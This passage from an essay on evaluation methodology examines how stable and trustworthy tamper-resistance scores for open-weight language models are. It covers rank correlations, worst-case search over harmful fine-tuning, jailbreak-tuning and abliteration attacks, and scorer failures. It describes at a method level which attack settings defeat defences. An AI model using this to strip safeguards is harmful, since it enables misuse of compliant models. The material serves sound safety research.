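Removing A takes out the only unstable model. If D is removed instead, A is as unstable as before, but the remaining models are closer together, so that instability is much larger relative to the differences between them. An evaluator could therefore raise the coefficient by adding a very weak model that is already easy to tell apart from the others. When Anand restricted the comparison to ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9–4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four question sets.

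### Rank correlation and near-ties

Kendall's rank correlation measures directly how well two rankings agree. For every pair of models, the evaluator checks whether both configurations put the same model ahead. If $P$ pairs agree and $Q$ pairs disagree, and there are no exact ties, then for $k$ models

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{k(k-1)/2}$$

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

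The four invented models form six pairs. A falls behind B and C between configurations 1 and 3, so two pairs change order and four keep the same order, which gives a correlation of (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The correlation between configurations 1 and 2 is 1.

Kendall's correlation ignores the size of the differences between scores. A reversal between models scoring 0.500 and 0.501 counts as much as one between models scoring 0.20 and 0.80. A low correlation can therefore come from large changes in the scores or from small changes among models that were almost tied.

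Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. They studied backdoors, hidden rules that make an image classifier give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain trigger. They trained classifiers with four kinds of backdoor, using five seeds for each, and ranked the backdoors by how visible a trace they left. The table shows four of the measures they used.

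| Measure | What it measures | Typical variation between seeds | Average Kendall's correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSWD | Shift in the model's internal representations | 1.4% | 0.33 |
| TUP | Channels that respond to the trigger and affect the output | 6.9% | 1.00 |
| TAC | Change in activations caused by the trigger | 16.5% | 0.67 |
| UCLC | Upper bound on a channel's influence | 16.6% | −0.07 |

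DSWD has the most stable values in the table, but its rankings agree less than those of TUP and TAC. Three of the four backdoors had DSWD values between 1.90 and 2.11 under every seed, so small changes could swap their ranks. TAC's values vary about twelve times as much as DSWD's in percentage terms. UCLC's values vary as much as TAC's, but its rankings hardly agree at all. An evaluator therefore needs both the variation in the values and the rank correlation to judge whether scores and rankings are stable.

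One remedy is to publish the correlation together with the gaps between neighbouring scores. Another is to decide beforehand how large a gap must be to matter, and then count how many pairs with a larger gap change order. In the invented table, both reversed pairs have gaps of at least 0.20 under configuration 1, so near-ties can't explain the reversals.

### Why a wide spread of models doesn't secure neighbouring ranks

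Rankings can change between configurations even when scores differ widely between models, though Dahlgren and Muhamed cite that wide spread as evidence of stable rankings. In the invented table, the variance between models is five times the variance between configurations, and A still falls from first place to third. The variance between configurations doesn't include the interaction between model and configuration, which in this table is part of a residual nearly as large as the variance between models.

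A small interaction can also reorder neighbours when there are many models. Imagine eleven models whose true scores are evenly spaced from 0.15 to 0.35, a range similar to that of TamperTest's scores. Neighbours are 0.02 apart, and the variance between models is 0.0044. Suppose that interaction and noise give each model's average score an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The ranking coefficient is then

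$$\frac{0.0044}{0.0044 + 0.0004} = 0.92$$

The difference between two neighbours has a standard error of $0.02\sqrt{2} = 0.028$, so each neighbouring pair has about a 24% chance of appearing in the wrong order. With ten such pairs, the evaluator should expect two or three mistakes. Most people would call the coefficient excellent, but it is high because the models at the top are easy to tell from those at the bottom. It doesn't show that models separated by the smallest gaps in TamperTest's ranking are in the right order.

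Anand therefore recommends reporting the smallest difference that an evaluation can detect. For two models tested under the same $n$ configurations, it is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{var(residual)}}{n}}$$

This figure doesn't depend on how spread out the other models are. It can also be estimated more precisely. In Anand's data, its confidence interval was about ±7%, while the interval for the variance between systems was over 100% of the estimate.

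With 30 questions and one judge, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale. Anand also collected 60 improvements claimed in published papers, and their median was 0.28 points. Most came from other benchmarks, so the comparison is rough, but all 17 improvements claimed on MT-Bench were smaller than the smallest detectable difference on that benchmark.

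For the invented table, the formula gives 0.24, six times the gap between the means of A and B. It also suggests that B and C are too close to separate, because their means are only 0.16 apart, even though B beats C under every configuration. The formula assumes that all models are equally unstable, but A accounts for 74% of the squared residuals, so 0.24 overstates the error for B, C and D and understates it for A.

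Real models can differ as much. In Gringras's scaffold study, DeepSeek V3.2's scores had an average range of 27.7 points across scaffolds, compared with 6.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, which had valid results on only three of the four benchmarks. Evaluators should check how much each model's scores vary before using one error figure for all models.

### Intervals for ranks

A ranking is more informative if it shows a range of plausible ranks for each model alongside its position. One way to calculate this range is a bootstrap. The evaluator draws configurations at random from those tested, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, then averages each model's scores over the drawn configurations and ranks the models. After repeating these steps many times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of each model's ranks as its range.

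Three configurations give 27 possible draws, few enough to calculate the result exactly. A ranks first in 20 of them, second in the six that include configuration 3 twice, and third in the one that includes it three times. Its interval runs from first to third place.

Another method compares every pair of models by calculating a confidence interval for the average difference in their scores across the configurations. One model counts as clearly better only if the interval excludes zero. A model's best plausible rank is one place below all the models clearly better than it, and its worst is one place above all the models clearly worse.

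B leads C by 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12 under the three configurations. The 95% interval for the average lead is 0.06 to 0.26, so B is clearly better. A leads B by 0.20 under two configurations and trails by 0.28 under the third, so the interval for its average lead is −0.65 to 0.73. The table shows the results of both methods for all four models.

| Model | Rank by mean | Plausible ranks, bootstrap | Plausible ranks, pairwise comparison |
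|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| B | 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| C | 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3–4 |

The bootstrap never ranks A last because it only resamples the three configurations tested, and A beats D under all of them. The pairwise method allows for configurations that hurt A even more, so its range for A's rank runs from first to last. The wider range seems to better reflect the uncertainty of having so few configurations. But with six comparisons at 95% confidence each, the chance of at least one error can be well above 5%, and correcting for this would give still wider ranges.

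The evaluator has to resample whole configurations rather than individual scores, because scores from the same configuration tend to move together. If the interval for a ranking coefficient is meant to apply to other models, the evaluator should also resample whole models. Tajalli and colleagues resampled whole attacks to calculate intervals for the agreement between their measures, and the intervals for two of their average correlations included zero. Both intervals would have excluded zero if they had treated every trained classifier as independent.

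### How few models or configurations are too few

The coefficient of 0.77 for the invented table is imprecise because it comes from only four models and three configurations. If the effects follow normal distributions, its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.98. With eleven models and four configurations, as in TamperTest's comparison of datasets, the interval around the same coefficient would still run from 0.42 to 0.93.

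Gringras had this problem with real data from five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and a method that could include a sixth model gave 0.37. The estimate for a larger test, with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, was 0.51, but it relies on variance components from the same five models. Gringras concludes that an interval this wide doesn't support using a single combined score to decide whether to deploy a model.

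Rank correlations have the same weakness. Two random rankings of three models are identical one time in six. Two random rankings of four models have a correlation of 0.67 or more just as often, so even fairly strong agreement may be due to chance.

The number of models and configurations needed depends on how close the models' scores are and how much the models interact with the configurations. With fewer than about ten models, or only two or three configurations, a coefficient reported without its interval is likely to mislead. Evaluators running a small test can still publish every model's score under every configuration. In the invented example, those twelve numbers show that A's score drops sharply under configuration 3, which readers can't tell from 0.77 or 0.33.

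## Scores when the attacker chooses the settings

Averages over configurations are the wrong basis for a security claim, because an attacker who has the weights can run an attack many times and keep the most harmful model. Two defences with similar averages can differ a lot against this attacker. In the three runs at a learning rate of 0.00005 that compared RepNoise with BECON, the RepNoise model gave harmful responses to 32.7% of questions on average and the BECON model to 33.4%. In each defence's most harmful run, the rates were 46.2% for RepNoise and 34.3% for BECON.

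The average is still useful because some attackers will try one popular recipe and give up if it fails. Hossain and colleagues publish an average over malicious attacks as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would need. But not every attacker has to search. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Once one skilled person has found effective settings and uploaded the modified model, anyone can get the worst-case result by downloading it.

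### How TamperBench searches for the worst case

TamperBench, in the version for the 2026 KDD conference, covers 21 models and the nine attacks below.

| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning, full | Trains all weights on harmful requests with compliant answers |
| Harmful fine-tuning, low-rank | Trains a small addition to the weights on the same data |
| Multilingual | Trains all weights on a French translation of the data |
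| Jailbreak-tuning (three attacks) | Adds a fixed jailbreak phrase to the harmful examples and uses low-rank fine-tuning |
| Benign fine-tuning, full and low-rank (two attacks) | Trains on text from books, with no harmful examples |
| Embedding | Leaves the weights alone and optimises artificial inputs that make the model comply |

Hossain and colleagues run each of the eight fine-tuning attacks 40 times on each model with different settings, producing 6,720 attacked models. The trials vary the learning rate, number of steps, schedule and prompt template, and the low-rank attacks also vary the rank. The optimizer, batch size and 1,350 training examples stay the same. Even ignoring the learning rate, a low-rank attack has 6 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 144 possible combinations, so 40 trials can't cover them all.

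Optuna, a Bayesian optimisation program, chooses the settings. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and proposes settings predicted to score well. After 40 trials, Hossain and colleagues discard those in which the attacked language model lost more than 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, then keep the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score. The highest score across all nine attacks is the language model's worst case.

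Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74, on a scale where 1 means full, specific and convincing compliance. None of the 21 models, including those with added defences, kept refusing under every attack.

The embedding attack was run with only one configuration per model because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. Its scores therefore come from a single try, while the scores they are compared with are the best of 40. If the embedding attack looks weaker than fine-tuning, that may be partly because nobody tuned its settings.

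Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with versions further trained as assistants. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the assistant versions of Qwen3 ended up less harmful than their base models at all four sizes, while the assistant versions of Llama ended up more harmful at all three. With the grader that runs locally, the gap was 0.17 for the smallest Llama model and 0.03 for the 8-billion-weight models in both families. The smaller gaps could easily be chance, although their direction was consistent within each family.

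### A defence that helped only on average

An earlier version of the benchmark used weaker attacks. Harmful fine-tuning used 64 examples, jailbreak-tuning mixed 2% harmful data into harmless text, and no attack with a set number of steps ran for more than 512 steps. In that version, a defence called Triplet lowered the average score over malicious attacks by 0.25 compared with undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hossain and colleagues suggested that Triplet might be the most robust of the defences that preserved capability, but it lowered the worst-case score by only 0.01.

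In the later version, which calls the method CRL, the attacks used more harmful data, ran longer and mixed no harmless text into jailbreak-tuning. The defended and undefended models both averaged 0.85 under the main grader. Because several things changed between the versions, the result can't be attributed to any one of them. But the earlier version's worst-case score, unlike its average, had already suggested that the protection wouldn't last.

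A test that fine-tunes an open-weight model on a mix of harmful and harmless data can make the model's defence look better than it is. Attackers originally mixed data this way to get past the checks of companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. An attacker who has the weights faces no such checks and so has no reason to dilute the harmful data.

### The limit on lost capability

A worst-case score depends on how much capability the attacked model is allowed to lose. In the earlier version, Hossain and colleagues also reported results without a limit on this loss. In those results, full fine-tuning cut the MMLU-Pro accuracy of a defended model called ReFAT from 40% to 0%.

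Raising the limit from 10% to 20% increased the harmfulness of three Qwen3 models and the Triplet model by 0.10 or more. No single limit suits every attacker, because one who wants abusive text can tolerate more damage to the model than one who needs expert technical help. Publishing the worst case at several limits, as Hossain and colleagues do, lets readers choose the limit that fits the attacker they have in mind.

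The search may also be weaker than it looks, because Optuna maximises harmfulness alone and the limit on lost capability applies only afterwards. If the most harmful settings tend to ruin a model, the search will keep returning to them, and perhaps only ten of the 40 trials will stay within the limit. The model's score is then the best of ten, which isn't comparable with another model's best of 35. Evaluators should publish the number of trials that stay within the limit or use a search that accounts for both harmfulness and capability from the start.

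Some trials will also pass the filter by luck. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 45% on the 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so the limit allows a loss of 4.5 points, or 25 questions. Suppose an attack truly lowers the model's accuracy by 15%, or 6.75 points. The standard error is about 2.1 points, so the measured loss will fall within the limit about one time in seven, assuming the starting accuracy is known exactly. Testing the winning trial again on new questions would catch many of these cases.

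### Tuning a defence against a weak attack

A developer can also search for the best settings, as Hossain and colleagues did when they tuned Booster and other defences against a weak attack. They first found the attack's most effective settings on the undefended model. They then searched each defence's settings, using 30 trials, for the version that did best against that one attack.

Booster's drop from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B is too large to be luck. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, picking the best of 30 equally good versions would lower the score by only about 0.06. The tuned defence did withstand the weak attack, but no defence in the comparison kept the score below 0.82 under the strong attack.

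Zloczower and colleagues say the problem arises because the developer has to commit to a defence before release, while the attacker can study the weights before choosing an attack. Evaluators should likewise search for attacks on the finished defence. They can reasonably start with the attack settings that worked best on the undefended model, but the defence may have changed which settings work best.

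Evaluators should also put equal effort into tuning each defence they compare. *INSEP* (2026) proposes a defence against abliteration, an attack that finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and removes it. In its comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, each of five defences gets 100 trials, so none can win just because its developers tuned it more. The evaluator still has to search for a strong attack on each defence.

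### What forty failed attacks rule out

Suppose an evaluator draws 40 configurations at random and they all fail. If a fraction $p$ of all configurations in the space would succeed, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest $p$ that the test can't exclude at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072$$

So up to about 7% of configurations could still break the model. If the true fraction is that high, an attacker who makes 100 further random tries will almost certainly find one that works:

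$$1 - (1 - 0.072)^{100} \approx 0.999$$

Even with ten tries, an attacker would then succeed slightly more often than not. The true fraction may be zero, but 40 failures can't establish that.

The evaluator would need far more tests to support a strong claim. To limit an attacker with 100 random tries to a 5% chance of success, $p$ has to be below about 0.0005. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 5,800 failed attacks in a row, or 58 tests for every try the attacker makes. Few evaluators could run that many fine-tuning attacks, so they have good reason to use everything known about a defence when choosing which attacks to run.

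The same reasoning applies to scores that aren't simply success or failure. If the evaluator draws $n$ random configurations and the attacker draws $m$ from the same space, each of the $n + m$ runs is equally likely to be the most harmful one. Assuming no ties, the attacker therefore beats the evaluator's worst case with probability $m/(n+m)$. If the evaluator tests 40 configurations and the attacker tries 100, that probability is about 71%. The formula doesn't measure how much more harmful the attacker's best run is, and the difference may be tiny if many configurations are about equally effective.

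Neither calculation applies exactly to TamperBench, because Optuna's later trials depend on the earlier ones. Forty failed trials chosen by Optuna are probably better evidence than 40 random failures if the scores differ enough to guide the search. When every trial scores close to zero, the search has little to guide it and may do hardly better than random sampling.

### Why the winner needs another run

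A search can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose all 40 configurations are equally effective and their scores differ only through normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 40 scores will on average be 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported worst case will be too high by about 0.065. This excess grows slowly with the number of trials.

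| Trials | Average excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.046 |
| 40 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 0.075 |
| 320 (40 trials for each of eight attacks) | 0.087 |

This problem also occurs in ordinary machine learning, where researchers often train many versions of a model and report the best. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) notes that the expected result then depends on how many versions they trained, which papers usually leave out. If scores on the data used for selection don't predict scores on the final test, choosing the best version amounts to choosing at random.

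To remove the excess, the evaluator has to rerun the winning configuration with new seeds and report the new scores. If all configurations were equal, the new scores would fall back to the mean. If the winner is better than the rest, most of its lead will remain.

How the evaluator should interpret a fall in the score depends on the source of the noise. Noise from the grader or the choice of test prompts doesn't help an attacker. But if a lucky order of the training data produced unusually harmful weights, the attacker can keep them. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator can save the weights from the winning run and test them on new prompts. If the score holds up on those prompts but falls when the attack is rerun with new seeds, the attack is unreliable, but a patient attacker can still use it.

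Repeating the whole search won't reveal the excess, because it will recur in every search. In the example with equal configurations, the best of 40 would vary between searches with a standard deviation of only about 0.014, half that of a single run. The worst-case score would look very stable even though it was 0.065 too high.

Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem in their cybersecurity tests by training their model on one set of hacking challenges, using a second to decide when to stop training, and keeping a third, the professional-level challenges, for the final evaluation. A lucky result on the second set therefore couldn't directly raise the final score. Researchers could divide the harmful prompts in a refusal test the same way.

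An excess of this size would hardly affect TamperBench's main finding, because subtracting 0.09 from a worst case of 0.74 still leaves a model that complies with a large share of harmful requests. It matters more when comparing models with similar scores. In the earlier version, the worst cases of three undefended models with about 8 billion weights were 0.82, 0.87 and 0.88. If all three scores were equally noisy, the excess would largely cancel out, but a model with noisier scores would have a larger excess and look less safe. Hossain and colleagues say that the small differences between these models may not be statistically significant.

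### The expected worst case for a given number of tries

A worst-case score applies only to the search budget used to find it. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for reporting results at every budget up to the one used. The formula was written for researchers who want the most accurate model, but it also works for an attacker who wants the most harmful one.

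Let $V$ be the harmfulness score of one random trial. The best of $n$ independent trials is at most $v$ only if every one of them is at most $v$, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

$$E[\max(V_1, \ldots, V_n)] = \sum_v v \left[ P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n \right]$$

where the sum runs over all possible scores. The evaluator doesn't know these probabilities but can estimate them from the trials already run, by counting what share of them scored at most $v$. The whole curve then costs no extra computing.

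Consider an invented example with 40 random trials on each of two models. Model A scores 0.20 in 36 trials and 0.80 in the other four. Model B scores 0.45 every time. For A, the formula gives

$$0.20 \times 0.9^n + 0.80 \times (1 - 0.9^n)$$

| Tries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

A is safer than B against an attacker who makes up to five tries, but less safe from the sixth try on. Anyone who ranks the two has to say how many tries the ranking assumes. Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data when they trained two kinds of text classifier. The simpler one had higher expected accuracy than the neural network when they ran fewer than ten trials, but lower when they ran more.

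The formula assumes independent random trials, so it doesn't fit results from Optuna. Dodge and colleagues also make no claim about budgets larger than the one tested. The curve always flattens near the highest observed score, because the calculation has no information about higher scores. A flat end is therefore not evidence that the evaluator has found the strongest attack.

The estimate also tends to be too low, since it treats the observed trials as the whole space. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) measures the errors of such estimators by repeatedly drawing 30 scores from a large set with a known maximum. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands that hold for the whole curve at once, whatever the distribution of scores. These bands are exact for the median of the best score and conservative for its mean. The paper's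 calculation also includes how much computing each trial takes, which matters here because 40 attacks of 1,024 steps take far more than 40 attacks of 16 steps.

### Testing whether a worst-case score is stable

A worst-case score is only the most harmful result found so far. Apart from random measurement error, it can underestimate the harm an attacker could achieve but not overestimate it. An evaluator can check how much the score might change by running more trials, trying a wider range of settings and changing the search method.

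Zloczower and colleagues recall a rule from research on adversarial attacks, which is to double the number of steps in an attack and confirm that its success doesn't increase. The same check works for the number of trials. With noise of 0.03, going from 40 trials to 80 raises the highest score by about 0.008 even if all configurations are equal, so only a clearly larger rise suggests that the first search was too short.

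Some attacks need few trials. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested abliteration on Llama models of three sizes. The full search covered 48 to 96 configurations, depending on the number of layers, but trying 20 at random recovered a similar share of the full search's success at every size. The search varied only two settings, the layer and a scaling factor, so fine-tuning attacks with many more settings may need a longer search.

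Hossain and colleagues tested two wider search spaces for low-rank fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 70 trials each. The baseline used 64 harmful examples and the AdamW optimizer. When the search could choose between AdamW, SGD and AdaFactor, the best configurations still used AdamW and the results were about as harmful as before. When the number of harmful examples rose to 3,000, the strongest trials reached a harmfulness score of about 0.7, clearly higher than with 64 examples at similar capability. The worst case for this model therefore depended on the amount of data but changed little with the choice of optimizer. The later version of TamperBench uses 1,350 examples, less than half as many as in that experiment.

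A wider search space contains all the old configurations, so its true worst case is at least as harmful as before. The search can still find a less harmful attack if the number of trials stays the same, because fewer of them test settings that work. The evaluator should increase the number of trials along with the space. It also helps to check whether the best attack is at the edge of a range. If it used the largest permitted number of steps, for example, that limit was probably too low.

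Some weaknesses depend on settings outside the search space. TamperBench lets the learning rate stay constant or taper off but doesn't vary the warmup, which Qi and colleagues changed to defeat TAR's protection of biosecurity knowledge. Optuna could not have found that attack, however many trials it ran. Nobody has tested whether a longer warmup would also raise the score of the TAR model in TamperBench.

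Qi and colleagues found the schedule manually, by studying the loss in failed runs, rather than with an automated search like Optuna's. Dodge and colleagues warn that manual searches are the hardest to reproduce, because each researcher makes different choices, and that adaptive programs such as Optuna are less reproducible than random sampling. For a security test, it makes sense to use all three. Random trials support the calculations above, adaptive search usually finds strong settings sooner, and a person can notice options that neither was set up to try. If the worst scores found by the three methods are within a margin of each other that the evaluator chose beforehand, the worst case at least doesn't depend on a single search method.

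An evaluator has to repeat the whole search to find out how much its result depends on chance. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) makes this point about tuning in general. An unbiased estimate needs a new, independent search for every repeat, so five repeats of a 40-trial search take 200 runs for each model and attack. Searching once and repeating only the winning configuration takes fewer runs but gives a biased estimate. Varying more of the other random choices in those repeats reduces the bias. An evaluator could repeat the full search only for models whose worst cases are close to each other or to a pass mark.

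Comparisons between models also need an equal search of attack settings for each model. Wallace and colleagues compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with three other open models that they hadn't fine-tuned, and they acknowledge that this underestimates the worst case for the other three. The imbalance was cautious for their purpose, which was to find out whether releasing gpt-oss would add to the danger from models already available. A full search on the others could only have made gpt-oss look less dangerous by comparison. In a ranking of tamper resistance, the same imbalance would favour whichever models the evaluator had attacked least.

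## Checking that a stable score responds to tamper resistance

A score can be perfectly stable and have nothing to do with tamper resistance. For example, the number of letters in a model's name stays the same whatever dataset, learning rate or seed the attacker uses, and its ranking coefficient is 1 if the models' names differ in length. Stability tests change only the attack, so they can't reveal a fault that affects every attack in the same way.

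No published score is as uninformative as this one, but a real score can be stable partly for the same reason. An evaluator therefore needs some checks that don't involve changing the attack settings.

### Scores that the attack hardly changes

A model could have a safety of 0.50 and a capability of 0.64 before an attack and at every checkpoint during it. Its TRI, the average of safety times capability over the attack, would be 0.32 for any dataset and batch size. That would put it level with Llama 3.2 3B, fourth in the TamperTest ranking. But a safety of 0.50 means the model answers half of the hazardous biology questions correctly. It may have no safeguard for the attack to remove, which would explain its stable score.

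This could apply to much of the TamperTest ranking, because eight of the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested have no added defence. Fine-tuning one of these models on biology texts may teach it a little more biology, but there is no removed knowledge to restore, so its TRI could depend mostly on what it knew at the start.

The starting scores could even explain why Qwen3 1.7B beat both the smaller Qwen3 0.6B and the larger Qwen3 4B. Suppose that larger models know more about everything, and that general accuracy is always 15 points higher than accuracy on hazardous biology. Before any attack, a model with 25% accuracy in biology would score 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. With 42.5% it would score 0.33, and with 70% only 0.26. The medium-sized model would score highest because it is more capable than the small model and knows less hazardous biology than the large one. The 15-point gap is invented,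 so this is only a possible explanation.

TamperTest measures every model before the attack begins, so it is easy to test whether the TRI ranking mostly reflects the models' starting scores. If ranking the models by those scores gives nearly the same order as the TRI, the attacks contributed little to the ranking. The evaluator can also run a sham attack, using the whole procedure with a learning rate of zero. The weights then stay the same, so any change in scores between checkpoints comes from the evaluation itself.

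A small drop from the starting score may still mean that the safeguard held, that there was no safeguard, or that the attack was too weak. To check whether the score distinguishes these cases, the evaluator needs models whose resistance is already known to differ.

### Models whose resistance is known to differ

The ordinary, circuit-broken and filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues would suit this check because they share an architecture and because filtering resisted fine-tuning for much longer than circuit breaking did. The table below gives invented TRI values for three such versions, assuming that capability stays at 0.60 and the evaluator tests the models every 100 steps for 500 steps.

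| Version | Safety before the attack | Safety from step 100 on | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Weak safeguard | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Strong safeguard | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The TRI differs by 0.19 between the strong safeguard and the weak one, but by only 0.02 between the weak safeguard and none. That 0.02 comes entirely from the measurement before the attack. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, the TRI can't show much about a safeguard that fails within the first 100 steps.

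The check also gives a better scale for judging stability than the spread of scores in a ranking, because that spread includes differences in what the models knew at the start. If real resistance changes the score by 0.19, then a shift of 0.022 from a change of batch size is about 12% of the effect that the evaluator is trying to measure.

Hossain and colleagues ran a similar check on their own versions of published defences. After a low-rank attack on Llama-2-7B, the StrongREJECT score was 0.18 without Booster and 0.03 with it. With TAR, the average over the five attacks in the original refusal tests fell only from 0.760 to 0.717. RSN-Tune, which retrains the neurons that respond to harmful requests, did not improve resistance to harmless fine-tuning, and neither did its developers' own code.

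A null result like the one for RSN-Tune could mean that the defence doesn't work or that the score can't detect the improvement. The first explanation is more likely, because the same score detected Booster's effect. But Booster's effect was at the bottom of the scale, so it gives little evidence about whether the score can separate two models at 0.80 and 0.85.

An attack that breaks every model also produces scores that are stable but uninformative. In the long attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, for example, all six defended versions of Llama-3.1 ended up about as harmful as the undefended model. Repeating those attacks with other seeds might well give the same scores, but those scores would still not show which defence lasted longest. If the models with known differences all get the same score, the evaluator should try a smaller attack budget before concluding that the score is useless.

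### What a model gets for guessing

An attacker can't get any knowledge out of a program that picks answers at random. On four-option exams, the program scores 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for capability, so its TRI is about 0.19 under every attack. That is higher than the TAR model's 0.145 and just below Llama 3.2 1B's 0.194.

This doesn't show that Llama 3.2 1B is guessing, because a model with a safety of 0.45 and a capability of 0.43 would have the same product and a fair amount of biology knowledge. The evaluator has to compare safety and capability separately with the values for guessing.

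It is also possible to correct for guessing. If a model has accuracy $a$ on questions with $o$ options, and either knows the answer or picks at random, the share of answers it knows is

$$k = \frac{a - 1/o}{1 - 1/o}$$

Safety then becomes $1 - k$ for the biology exam, and capability becomes $k$ for the general exams. A random guesser scores 1 × 0 = 0. The model that stays at 0.50 on the biology exam and 0.64 on the general exams scores 0.67 × 0.52 = 0.35. The correction also gives the scale a sensible maximum, because a model with perfect general knowledge and no hazardous knowledge scores 1 instead of the uncorrected TRI's 0.75.

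The assumption behind the formula is rather crude, since a model can often rule out some of the options. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-bio, so two models that are equally ignorant of biology could have a safety of 0.75 or 0.54, depending on whether they have learned to do this. With a capability of 0.60, their TRIs would be 0.45 and 0.32. O'Brien and colleagues made versions of the exam to prevent such shortcuts, and these are a better remedy than the formula.

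### Answers that the scorer can't read

The TAR model's 8.3% accuracy on WMDP-bio in TamperTest is too low to be explained by unlucky guessing. Someone guessing at random on a 100-question exam would get 8 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 attempts. The model's capability, 0.144, is also below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

The most likely cause is that the scorer counted unreadable answers as wrong. If the model guessed whenever it gave a readable answer, about a third of its answers were readable on the biology exam and about 58% on the others. This is an inference from the averages. Dahlgren and Muhamed used Inspect's multiple-choice scorer but don't report how many answers it failed to read or how it counted them.

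A model can also score far below chance by identifying the right answer and selecting a different one. This would be more worrying, because the model would still contain the knowledge and an attacker might only have to reverse its choices. Counting the readable answers would show which explanation is right.

Other results fit the explanation of unreadable answers. The first TAR model scored about 25% on the standard version of WMDP-bio, which always yields an answer because it only compares the probabilities of the four letters. Hossain and colleagues found that, even before an attack, 22% of the TAR model's MMLU-Pro responses gave the text of an option instead of its letter. The undefended model always included the letter. The 22% is smaller than the share the TamperTest averages imply, but the prompts were different and TamperTest mostly measured the model during attacks.

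Unreadable answers make a model look both safer and less capable, which moves the two parts of the TRI in opposite directions. For TAR, they probably lowered the score overall. If each unreadable answer got a quarter of a point, the average for a guess, both accuracies would be around 25% and the TRI would rise from 0.145 to about 0.19. The model would still be near the bottom, but roughly level with Llama 3.2 1B.

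Two other defences in TamperBench show how a broken model can produce a stable score. One of them, CTRL, rewrites training data to make it safer. It cut the MMLU-Pro accuracy of Llama 3 8B models from about 40% to 8%, while guessing would give 10% because each question has ten options. Hossain and colleagues read the responses and found that the model kept repeating the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. When they removed the examples, accuracy was again 8%, but the model now gave wrong answers or repeated the word "assistant". Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the result was robust to the choice of prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data caused a similar collapse, so CTRL's rewriting wasn't the cause.

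T-Vaccine, a defence that concentrates its safety training on selected layers, also fell to about 8%. The model usually copied a worked example, stopped before answering or answered wrongly. Without the examples, it scored 7% and often refused harmless questions.

The remedy is to publish separate counts of right, wrong and unreadable answers for each model at each checkpoint. An average over many models isn't enough. In TamperBench, the simple marking software agreed with a language model's marking 98.4% of the time on models other than TAR, so an overall agreement rate could easily have hidden the software's failure on that one model.

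Tests of refusal have a similar problem, because a model can get a low harmfulness score without refusing anything. Hossain and colleagues read ten responses to harmful requests from each of several models, before and after low-rank fine-tuning. Before the attack, the smallest Llama base model refused none of the requests. It continued nine of them as if they were pieces of text, and its tenth response was incoherent. After the attack, eight of the ten responses contained a reply. The model's harmfulness score therefore rose largely because it had learned to answer requests, not because it had stopped refusing them. Ten responses is a small sample, but reading them takes little time and shows whether a model with a low score was refusing at all.

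### Poor answers that look like safety

Refusal rates make it possible to estimate how much of the harmfulness gap between the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B (0.76 against 0.84) comes from the quality of their answers. A refusal scores zero on StrongREJECT, so a model's average score is roughly

$$\text{harmfulness} \approx (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{quality of the other answers}$$

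The small model refused 12% of the time, so the answers it gave had an average quality of 0.76/0.88 = 0.86. The large model refused 10% of the time, and its answers averaged 0.93. If the small model's answers had been as good as the large one's, it would have scored 0.88 × 0.93 = 0.82. Answer quality therefore explains about three quarters of the gap in scores, and refusal explains the rest.

The utility constraint doesn't remove this effect. It compares each attacked model with its own performance before the attack, so a weak model that stays weak passes easily. Changing the attack settings wouldn't expose the effect either, because a small model writes poor answers after most attacks.

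Poor answers matter when estimating danger, since vague or mistaken instructions are less useful to an attacker, but they aren't evidence of a safeguard. If a developer scaled up the small model with the same safety training, its apparent resistance might disappear.

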